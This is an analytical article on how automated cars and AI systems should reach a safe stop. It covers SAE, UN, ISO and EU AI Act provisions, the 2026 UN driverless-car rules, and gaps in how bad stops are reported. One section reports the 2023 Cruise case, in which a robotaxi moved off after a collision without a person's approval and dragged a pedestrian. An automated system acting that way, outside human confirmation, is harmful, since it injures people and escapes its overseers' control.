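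SAE defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The 2018 edition said only "a condition", according to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), so the requirement to stop was added later. Despite the word "minimal", the definition requires only that the risk be reduced. The UN's 2026 rules for driverless cars use the weaker term "mitigated risk condition". SAE's definition covers only crashes, whereas BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) refers to "a collision or other loss", which could include passengers breathing smoke in a tunnel.

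The main difference between levels 3 and 4 is who must bring the car to a minimal risk condition. A level 3 system prompts a person in the car or at a remote console to take over, then keeps driving for at least several seconds. That person can drive on if the car still works, but must otherwise bring it to a minimal risk condition. The responsibility stays with the person even if he has fallen asleep. A level 4 system must be able to reach the condition without help, and its designers may prevent passengers from taking over. A system that can do this only when there is a clear shoulder is still level 3, however often one is available.

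SAE's example of a level 4 fallback is a car that pulls onto the shoulder, turns on its hazard lights, disables its motor and calls for roadside help. As in a category 1 stop, the car cuts power to the motor after the controlled stop. Until then it needs electricity, working steering and a computer to control it, so a level 4 car typically has a backup power source and a second computer.

### When the driving system is out of action

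The driving system can perform the fallback only if it is at least partly working. If the main and backup power both fail, or the computers crash, something else has to stop the car. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy, a vehicle function separate from the driving system that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. For example, a simple brake controller with its own small battery could apply the brakes when it stops receiving commands, much as a crane stops when it loses its radio signal.

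SAE treats failure mitigation as outside the scope of J3016, so J3016 sets no standard for the worst failures. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended that a car always keep enough sensing and control to make a controlled stop. A car that can drive at 120 km/h should hold enough power in reserve to brake to a stop from that speed. Once stopped, it should stay still without power, as a car on a hill would with a mechanical parking brake.

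The two kinds of stop can be hard to tell apart from outside the car. In the consortium's examples, a car whose sensors contradict each other stops in its lane and has reached a minimal risk condition. A car blinded by a swarm of insects also stops in its lane, but the consortium counts this as failure mitigation because the driving system is incapacitated. Both cars obstruct the driver behind. A regulator who counted only how often cars reached a minimal risk condition would learn little about where they stopped.

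Passengers may also have an emergency stop for events such as a fire or an attacker in the cabin. SAE describes a lever that signals the driving system to stop, after which the system either pulls over or stops in its path. Such a control need not cut power directly, as a factory's red button does. Stopping through the driving system may let the car avoid halting on a railway crossing, but the stop then depends on software whose malfunction may be why the passenger pulled the lever.

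### From transition demand to standstill

Unlike J3016, which has no time or braking limits, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets both for automated lane-keeping systems. It covers driving on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver can do something else, such as watch a film on the car's screen, but must be available to take over. The first version took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

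Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h when heavy rain makes its sensors unreliable. The sequence is as follows:

1. As soon as the system detects the problem, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. It turns off the film and keeps driving, possibly more slowly.
2. Within 4 seconds it must make the demand more insistent.
3. The driver can take over by holding the steering wheel, if the system can confirm that he is paying attention, for example by looking at the road.
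4. If he doesn't respond, the system starts what the UN calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².
5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on, the car may not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

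The last step resembles the factory rule that resetting a button must not start the machine. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of changes, describes four supplements adopted up to June 2025. One changed the terms for the system's status after an engine start, but none of the summaries mentions a change to the 10-second or 4 m/s² figures.

If the car keeps its speed during the wait and then brakes evenly, the braking distance is v² / (2 × 4):

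| | 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) | 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the 10-second wait | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | about 200 m | about 520 m |
| Total time | 14 s | 19 s |

These distances also determine when the system must demand that the driver take over before an event it knows about in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit where its domain ends. The United Nations requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that is at least 520 m ahead.

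None of the figures in the table is an upper limit, because ten seconds is the shortest wait before an ordinary manoeuvre and 4 m/s² is the hardest braking the system should normally aim for. A car that waited 15 seconds and braked at 2 m/s² would travel 868 m from 130 km/h and still be within both limits. IEC's half second for radio-controlled machines is a maximum. The main danger with a crane is that it stops too late, while a car on a motorway can also cause an accident by stopping too abruptly.

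Gentler braking reduces the gap that the driver behind needs. Suppose both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², he needs a gap of about 81 m to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 4 m/s², he needs only about 14 m. The UN classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which the system should reserve for an imminent collision. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system may exceed 4 m/s² very briefly, for example to jolt the driver awake, or when there is a severe failure.

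After a severe failure, such as brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the system may also begin the manoeuvre without the wait, which saves 361 m of travel at 130 km/h. The manufacturer must declare beforehand which failures will have this effect and demonstrate the system to a technical service, an outside body that tests the car on a track and on public roads before an authority approves it. This requirement is stricter than the European rule for most factory machines, which lets makers assess their own products.

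The UN is less exact about where the car should stop. The car must head for the place that offers the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", and the listed places range from an emergency lane to the car's own lane. Since 2023, a system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so a car at motorway speed should normally be able to reach the shoulder.

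An automated car that brakes before changing lanes may no longer be able to leave its lane safely. The system has to check for traffic behind, and if it detects none, it must assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond the range of its sensors, travelling at 160 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit. Under the UN's usual assumptions about the other driver's reaction and braking, a car moving into a slower lane at 130 km/h needs about 31 m of clear road behind it. If it has already slowed to 80 km/h, it needs about 87 m.

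### Straight stops and in-lane stops

The international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres is ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024). ISO divides them into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder, and allows the system to change from one type to another partway through. Part 1 has detailed requirements and test procedures for only the two simplest types. In a type 1 manoeuvre, the straight stop, the car slows down without following the curve of the road. In type 2, the in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lane markings.

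Stopping in a straight line differs little from stopping along the lane at low speed, but the difference is large on a motorway. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, gentle enough that most drivers would hardly notice it, a car that brakes in a straight line from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² ends up about 0.6 m from the centre of its lane. A car 1.8 m wide would still just fit in a 3.5 m lane. From 130 km/h it would end up about 13 m from the centre, more than three lanes away or through the barrier. ISO has separate clauses for the two types of stop on speed, detection and stopping position. A straight stop needs less working equipment, so it remains useful when the car has lost track of its lane.

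ISO says the car should aim to stop as safely as it can rather than as quickly as possible. It may break a traffic rule to do this, for instance by stopping where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system may not return to normal operation by itself, even if the fault disappears. Collision avoidance stays active, so a car slowing gently because a sensor has failed can still brake hard to avoid hitting a child.

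The standard does not cover how a system should detect its own failures or decide to begin the manoeuvre. ISO explains that there are many possible triggers and that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. The terms for the stop also vary. If a level 3 user ignores the request to take over, ISO and the UN call the stop a minimal risk manoeuvre, while SAE may class it as failure mitigation. Because the tests start after the system has decided to stop, a car could pass all of them and still begin stopping too late.

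### Matching the end state to what still works

A level 4 car with one failed camera can do much more than a car with only its brakes left. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a level 4 car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different degrees of damage. A car's safety case applies only within its operational design domain, so the system needs strategies for staying inside that domain throughout the trip. The minimal risk condition is one of those strategies.

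A hierarchy for a robotaxi might look like this:

| What still works | Where the car could end up |
|---|---|
| Everything except one duplicated part | At its depot, after a slower drive |
| All-round sensing, steering, motor and brakes, but no spares | On a wide shoulder or in a parking place |
| Forward sensing, steering and brakes | Stopped in its lane |
| Brakes only | Stopped in a straight line |

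The option in the top row is not always the safest, because the car has to keep driving to complete it. Suppose one of two computers has failed, and the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours. A half-hour drive to the depot then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending with no working computer. Driving on may be safer than stopping in a tunnel but riskier than pulling onto an empty shoulder 50 m away. SAE International accepts that a system may weigh the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place, but does not specify how.

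The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium used two broad categories, "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path", and preferred the first whenever possible. In one of its examples, a car in stop-and-go traffic has lost its main power supply and may use up its reserve before it reaches the side of the road. If the reserve lasts 60 seconds and the final stop needs 10, the car can look for a gap for 50 seconds. After that it has to use the remaining power to stop where it is. The consortium asked standards writers for criteria on when to give up parking and stop in the lane, since J3016 has none. Without such criteria, two makers could set very different limits for the same car and both claim to have reached a minimal risk condition.

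### If every system can reach it

SAE allows the minimal risk condition to vary with the failure, the domain and the surroundings, and says it may consist of stopping in the current path. In January 2022 the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. A level 4 system is defined as one that reaches a minimal risk condition without human help, but if that condition is whatever state a given system can still reach, the system always reaches it. A car that can only brake to a halt in its own lane when the driver fails to respond would then be level 4, although engineers have long regarded such a car as typical of level 3, and level 3 would cease to exist.

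SAE couldn't defend the definition by replying that J3016 is a vocabulary and was never meant to set a minimum, because a vocabulary still has to distinguish its terms. One of SAE's own examples also supports Smith. It describes a level 3 system that can reach a minimal risk condition when there is a clear shoulder but not when there isn't. If stopping in the lane counted, the system could reach the condition in both situations.

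Smith proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. He gives three examples of a level 4 car that has to stop:

| What happens | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
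|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stopped in the lane | Stopped on the shoulder |

In the first two cases, no driving system could have done better. After the deer strike, the wheels, brakes and steering still work and the shoulder may be empty, but the system can't detect whether the way there is clear. Stopping in the lane may be its best remaining option. Smith would want it to do that, but he would record the result as a failure. A human driver blinded by the same deer might also stop in the lane. Smith answers that engineers can give a car spare sensors but can't redesign a human.

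His proposal sets a minimum requirement that the car stop outside an active traffic lane unless the surroundings or the rest of the vehicle prevent it. At level 3 the human must achieve this, and at level 4 the driving system must. A maker could no longer lower the standard by building a worse system. If a car without an adequate backup battery loses its main power and stops in the fast lane, the missing battery does not excuse the failure. Under SAE's wording, the same stop could count as a success. An arms maker could similarly label whatever its weapon does after a fault a "safe state".

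The UN's wording on where to stop is close to Smith's attainable condition, because the "given circumstances" include system failures. The requirement that faster cars be able to change lanes adds part of his floor, but it applies to the car's design, so stopping in the lane is not a failure if the deer has destroyed the sensors needed to change lanes.

### Where the driving system ends

Smith concedes that his distinction requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to draw. He asks whether a brake actuator, which turns commands into brake pressure, belongs to the driving system. If so, its failure does not excuse stopping in the lane, as a vehicle failure might. SAE acknowledges that the driving system and the vehicle can share computers and code, but it already relies on the same line when it assigns fallback to the driving system and failure mitigation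 to the vehicle.

For cars with a steering wheel and pedals, the United Nations already has a workable test for distinguishing vehicle failures from driving-system failures. It defines a severe vehicle failure as one that would also affect manual driving, such as a loss of brakes or tyre pressure. A severe failure of the lane-keeping system is specific to automated operation, such as the loss of its control unit. By this test, the broken driveshaft in Smith's examples is a vehicle failure because it would also hamper a human driver. The loss of sensors is a driving-system failure because an alert human could still steer to the shoulder. A failed brake actuator is a driving-system failure if the car's design lets the pedal work without it.

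The test is weaker for a robotaxi with no pedals, because nobody can drive it manually for comparison. The test also gives makers a reason to have systems share parts. Suppose a single battery powers the driving computer and the electric steering. If it fails, nobody can steer the car, so the maker can call this a vehicle failure and treat a stop in the fast lane as the expected condition. If the computer and steering had separate batteries, losing the computer's battery would count as a failure of the driving system.

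An assessor could close this gap by comparing the robotaxi with an ordinary car of similar size on the same road. If a driver in that car could have reached the shoulder after losing one battery, the robotaxi should be able to do so too. Its maker would then have to fit a second battery or record the stop in the lane as a failure.

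## Driverless cars that stopped in the wrong place, and the rules of 2026

A driving system with working brakes, steering and sensors can still choose the wrong fallback if it has misclassified what just happened. This occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved off to pull over, dragging her underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

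Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's outside lawyers, found that the software had classified the impact as a side collision. In fact, the front of the car had hit the pedestrian and the car had run her over. Pulling over makes sense after a side collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. It was wrong here only because the pedestrian was under the car.

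Nobody could have corrected the mistake in time. The whole pull-over took about four seconds, assuming the car sped up and braked evenly, and a remote operator would have had to notice the movement, understand it and send a stop command within that time. The Cruise car began moving again without a person's approval, whereas a factory robot that has stopped because someone walked into its cell normally stays stopped until a person resets it.

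The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, a $1.5 million penalty over its first crash reports, which had left out the dragging.

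### Harm from the manoeuvre, the place and the numbers

In the Cruise case, the car did the additional harm while moving to its stopping place. Its final position, near the side of the road, would have been a good one for an empty car, so an inspector who looked only at that position would have found little wrong.

A car can also stop gently, hit nobody and still do harm because of where it stops. Suppose it loses a sensor and halts across the exit of a fire station. Its passengers are safe, but a fire engine has to wait. The harm grows with every minute the car stays there. The operator therefore needs a way to move it, and a firefighter may need one too, but a rule that covers only stopping provides for neither.

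Large fleets add the risk that many cars stop together. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis is stuck in a bad place 0.1% of the time, so that on average one is stuck at any moment. If the cars got stuck independently, the chance of finding ten or more stuck at once would be about one in ten million. But cars in the same fleet share software, maps and a mobile network, so a single fault can cause a common-cause failure, in which hundreds of cars stop and the safety response itself does the damage.

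Remote help can run out at the same moment. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars needs a person's help once every ten hours, for two minutes each time. That keeps three or four operators busy on average, so a company with ten has plenty to spare. But if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and 500 cars ask for help at once, the ten operators need 100 minutes to answer them all. Some cars will have blocked their lanes for more than an hour and a half, even though each did what its designer intended.

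An approval test on one car would not show how the whole service behaves when something the cars share fails. The maker has to provide that evidence, and an assessor has to ask for it.

### The two sets of UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts with largely the same technical content because countries regulate cars under two different treaties.

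UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. An authority in one member country examines a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into its national law. A member that decides it can't must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

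Neither text bound any carmaker on the day of the vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) received the text from the treaty's committee on 28 July, and members have six months from the notification to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. In the United States, NHTSA has so far opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

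The new rules take a different approach from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, which sets a ten-second wait and a braking limit. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the new rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports from the road than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. They still include a few numbers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment proposed in May put the deceleration for a fallback at 4 m/s² in one annex table. Regulation 157 uses the same figure.

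Drafters had reason to avoid a long list of numbers, because no single waiting time suits every situation a robotaxi can face. A lane-keeping system works on motorways, where a fixed sequence usually makes sense, but a robotaxi can meet a flooded underpass, a street market or a crash scene on the same trip. The drawback is that two authorities can disagree about whether the same evidence is good enough.

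### When a car must reach a mitigated risk condition

The 2026 rules use "mitigated risk condition" for what SAE J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition". In May, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters replaced one of the last uses of the older terminology in Regulation 185, changing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

*The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes how the rules divide automated driving features into two types. An ADSF-1 feature, like a level 3 system, needs a fallback user, meaning a person who can take over when asked. The system must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If no fallback user is available, or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature, like a level 4 system, works without a fallback user.

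An ADSF-2 car may still have people inside, which led to a dispute over the wording of the official guidance. A draft implied that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for the mitigated risk condition, and SAE International objected in April. Its proposed correction, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would require both types to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after the car leaves its operational design domain. The correction matters because the lower standard would have applied to the cars with nobody to correct a bad stop.

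A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, names several events that can make a minimal-risk condition necessary: collisions, faults, an exit from the operational design domain, a failed handover to the fallback user and "remote termination". Another British paper describes remote termination as disabling automated driving features until somebody rescinds the order. It therefore lasts like a latched emergency stop, but the software would have to stop a moving car before the features were disabled.

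Handing control back to a person needs similar care. In the car rules, "deactivation" means that the system passes the driving to the user, which is different from deactivating a weapon. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council have proposed that the system keep safe control until the handover is complete, while gradually reducing its own steering and braking. If the user isn't paying attention when the time runs out, the system would have to cancel a handover that it had started itself and take the car to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the system could carry on driving. Pressing "off" would then be a request that the system could decline, which makes sense on a motorway but is not how people expect a factory stop button to work.

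### Staying put after a collision

The January draft of the global regulation required a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group of carmakers and suppliers. Under that rule, the Cruise car in San Francisco would have stayed where it first stopped. The car would only have had to detect that it had hit something, not whether the impact came from the side or the front, which the Cruise software got wrong.

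The Alliance objected that the rule seems to assume that a police officer or other agent will be nearby soon after any collision. In some parts of the United States help takes a long time to arrive, so a car that has lightly bumped a bollard might block a road for an hour. The objection is fair, but the harm it describes is delay, whereas a car that moves off can crush someone. A reasonable compromise would let the car move once a person confirms that nobody is under or against it, and require it to stay still otherwise.

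Even staying put can't be an absolute rule. A car knocked onto a railway crossing has to move off it, and a wheel resting on someone's leg keeps doing harm while the car stands still. The emergency-stop standard for factories deals with the second problem by protecting the means of releasing trapped people. On the street, the rescuers may be passers-by unfamiliar with the car, so the operator has to be able to tell them how to move it through a speaker or screen.

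### The safety case and the people who check it

The safety case is the maker's argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the rules, it consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a maker might claim that its car won't drag a person after a collision, and argue that the car detects every impact above a certain force and then holds its brakes. The evidence could include crash tests with dummies, simulations and records from cars already on the road.

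This structure can expose gaps that a list of passed tests would hide. If all the test dummies stood upright in front of the car, the evidence wouldn't cover a person whom another vehicle had thrown sideways into its path. A reviewer can ask about that before anyone is hurt. But the reviewer has to think of the question, and usually knows the car far less well than the author of the argument.

Makers must combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and document how each feature responds to failures. Permitted responses include a fallback, duplicated parts, different kinds of equipment for the same job, and the removal of automated functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A June 2026 amendment requires makers to record each simulator's scope and limits. A simulator that models traffic well may model a person under a car badly or not at all.

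The safety case covers a particular feature. The maker also needs a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and handling changes. The rules require outside audits of this system over the life of the product. Separating the two is useful because a driverless car changes with its software, so a safety case written in January may no longer describe the car in June, and someone has to be responsible for noticing. Cruise's poor first reports to regulators were a failure of management rather than of braking or steering.

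The general target is for the car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The industry and its consumer critics agree that this is too vague. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, asked NHTSA to say how it would measure equivalence if it used the standard. The Alliance wants performance measures based on specific traffic scenarios, because nobody has defined how well a competent and careful human drives. It also objects to the draft's absolute requirement that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", because sensors get blocked and cars cannot stop instantly.

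Consumer Reports and the Alliance differ over who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance would let a separate team inside the company do the independent review, and it opposes government review before cars go on sale. It argues that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. That argument deserves some suspicion, because the Alliance's members would save time and money if regulators accepted it. The shortage of examiners is a real problem, but training some would be a better response than letting makers examine themselves.

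Regulation 185 requires an approval authority to assess the safety case. In the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect appears, a safety case could stay in the company's files until a crash. The Alliance also fears that lawyers suing a maker could obtain those files and use candid risk analyses as admissions. That fear may be justified, and it gives engineers a reason to leave their doubts out of the safety case, where they are most needed.

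### Fourteen seconds of images

Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related events. Late in the drafting, the forum's experts made it mandatory to record images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after an event. These images would normally show what led to an impact and what the car did next.

The recorder's images may not show an entire fallback. Under Regulation 157, a minimum risk manoeuvre at 130 km/h can take 19 seconds from the first request to standstill, including a ten-second wait. If the images ran for only 7 seconds after the request, they would end before the car began to brake. To capture the rest, the recorder would have to treat the start of braking or the final stop as a new event. Other recorded data could fill part of the gap, but speed and steering angle wouldn't show that the car had stopped in front of an ambulance.

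### Which bad stops makers must report

Makers must quickly notify authorities of critical occurrences, follow with short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and send periodic reports on broader trends. Reportable events include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance complains that someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy could trigger a report.

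One reportable occurrence is an "ADS failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary". SAE proposed a revised text for this entry in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE's explanation was that the regulation doesn't require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other road users on the way. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place either. SAE's reading would sort some bad stops as follows:

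| What happens | Does the car reach the condition? | Report under this entry? |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its brakes and rolls into a junction | No | Yes |
| It stops across the exit of a fire station | Yes | No |
| It makes a cyclist swerve while pulling over, then parks | Yes | No |
| It pulls over with a pedestrian underneath | Yes | No, but the injury needs its own report |

SAE may have wanted to stop the guidance from demanding reports that the regulation doesn't, rather than to complain. The guidance is supposed to explain the rules "without introducing new obligations", as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it. Either way, the reading leaves out most of the harm caused by where a car stops and much of the harm caused by the manoeuvre. Authorities would learn that a car had blocked a fire engine only if the stop also triggered another reporting entry or the fire service complained.

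The omission also weakens makers' incentive to design cars that find a better place to stop. A maker whose car stops in its lane as soon as anything goes wrong would have few failures to report. One whose car looks for a shoulder and occasionally runs out of power on the way would have more, even if its cars usually stopped in much better places. Bryant Walker Smith identified the same problem in SAE's definition, where it affects how cars are classified rather than the statistics about them.

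Consumer Reports asked for reports to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the car prompted a person to intervene or began a fallback, and whether a remote assistant was involved. It also asked for the distance driven under automation. Ten bad stops in 100,000 km would be a much worse record than ten in 100 million km. Adding the place and duration of each stop would take little extra work, since the car already has this data.

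American regulators are revising their reporting rules. NHTSA plans to extend and modify its existing crash-reporting scheme, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supports replacing reports of every "disengagement", when a test driver takes over, with reports of takeovers after safety-relevant system failures. This would remove many routine events that are of little use to a regulator. But a car with every part working normally can still stop in a bad place because it can't interpret an unlit traffic light. A rule that only requires reports after system failures could miss that.

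### Where the car may end up

The rules define when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but the drafters left how the car reaches it, and what the end state is, to the guidance document. Under wording proposed for that document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, the car should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Acceptable end states include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space. The appropriate choice depends on the situation and on what the system can still do.

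The part about the parking brake is the most definite. The list of places is far looser, since it includes nearly everywhere a car could stop on a road and gives no criterion for choosing between them. A maker could cite the list to defend stopping in a lane beside an empty shoulder, although the separate duty to aim for a safe place when leaving the operational design domain would count against that defence.

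Under a more specific proposal for level 3 and 4 systems, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a level 3 car would aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic, but could stop in its lane if a severe failure made the roadside unsafe. The maker would then have to show that the failure was severe enough. Preferring the roadside to the lane would still have failed in San Francisco, where the roadside was the wrong choice for a reason the software hadn't recognised. The rule needs an exception for collisions that applies before this preference.

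The guidance isn't final. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters decided at the end of April not to explain how the fallbacks of ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 cars might differ, because they had not fully explored the differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum's expert group on automated vehicles asked in September for a revised version to go to the forum, which would consider it in November 2026 and might adopt it in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore take effect before the guidance on its most contested term is settled.

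Individual countries may also go beyond the global text. China's representative told the expert group in January that her country's regulation would build on it with more detailed provisions. If those include ranked stopping places or limits on how long a stopped car may block traffic, other authorities could copy them.

A second phase of drafting has begun. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals no later than January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain's September paper reopened basic questions about the mitigated risk condition, including how to define it, how to assess the remaining risk, whether to disable the feature afterwards, and what the maker must record and report. Britain has also suggested possible new requirements for cases where a car doesn't get the remote support it was designed to receive. Those would come closest to dealing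 with the 500 robotaxis waiting for ten operators. A useful requirement would limit how long a car may wait in a traffic lane for an answer before it must move out of the way by itself.

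## Stop provisions in AI law and general standards, 2021 to 2026

Cars are similar enough that UN drafters could picture the stop they were regulating. General AI laws cover software as different as face comparison and chlorine dosing at a waterworks, and no single stopping time or end state would suit both. Lawmakers have mostly required that somebody be able to stop the system, without specifying how. The best-known example is one sentence in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which does not cover weapons.

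### Article 14, phrase by phrase

Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. In July 2026 lawmakers clarified that software that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. In a lift, a program that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but one that shortens waiting times normally would not.

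Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply the system so that its overseers can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state".

The deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns the overseers. Anyone near a factory robot should be able to reach its stop button, but Article 14 does not give the right to stop the system to a traveller wrongly flagged by face recognition, or to a passer-by who can see that something is going wrong.

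Having a stop button doesn't ensure that anyone will press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his shirt in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers the means to stop a system, but the duty to act is in Article 26(5), which requires the deployer to suspend a system that it has reason to think dangerous.

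Overseers must have these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its product needs a weaker stop than others, or none. The provider may build the oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The stop could therefore consist only of instructions in the user's manual. Overseers also need only be able to "intervene" or "interrupt", and correcting one output may count as intervening without stopping anything.

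The phrase "similar procedure" in Article 14 sets no technical requirements. The factory standard for emergency stops requires one human action, a command that overrides every other function and a button that latches. Read literally, Article 14 would accept a menu item inside the program that has frozen. A provider would have trouble defending that design, because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but an inspector would have to rely on that general word rather than on a specific rule about stop buttons.

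The last phrase, on the safe state, adds the most. Suppose an AI system at a waterworks adjusts a chlorine valve every minute and has just opened it too far. If an operator presses stop and the software simply halts, the valve stays open and the overdose continues. Closing the valve completely would let untreated water through. The safe state is probably a simple controller that takes over with a fixed dose and sounds an alarm. A provider that only had to make its software halt could ignore what happens to the water afterward. However, the Act doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to choose one and justify the choice.

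### How "safe state" got into the law

The stop provision in the European Commission's 2021 proposal ended at "similar procedure" and did not mention a safe state. The European Parliament added the safe state in its amendments of June 2023, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It also added an exception that would have waived the stop requirement if human interference increased the risks or "would negatively impact the performance", judged by the current state of the art.

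The final law kept the safe-state requirement and dropped the exception. This was an improvement, because nearly every stop reduces performance, and a provider could have used the performance half of the exception to avoid fitting one. The half about increased risk addressed a real problem, since stopping some systems abruptly is dangerous. The safe-state requirement handles that problem better, because the designer has to find a safe way to stop the system instead of leaving the stop out.

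The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Lawmakers were willing to set a figure where one could apply to every system of a kind, but they set none for how fast a stop must work or how often it may fail.

### Later dates, and a separate route for machinery

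The duties on high-risk systems should have started to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the law firm page Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these dates:

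| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

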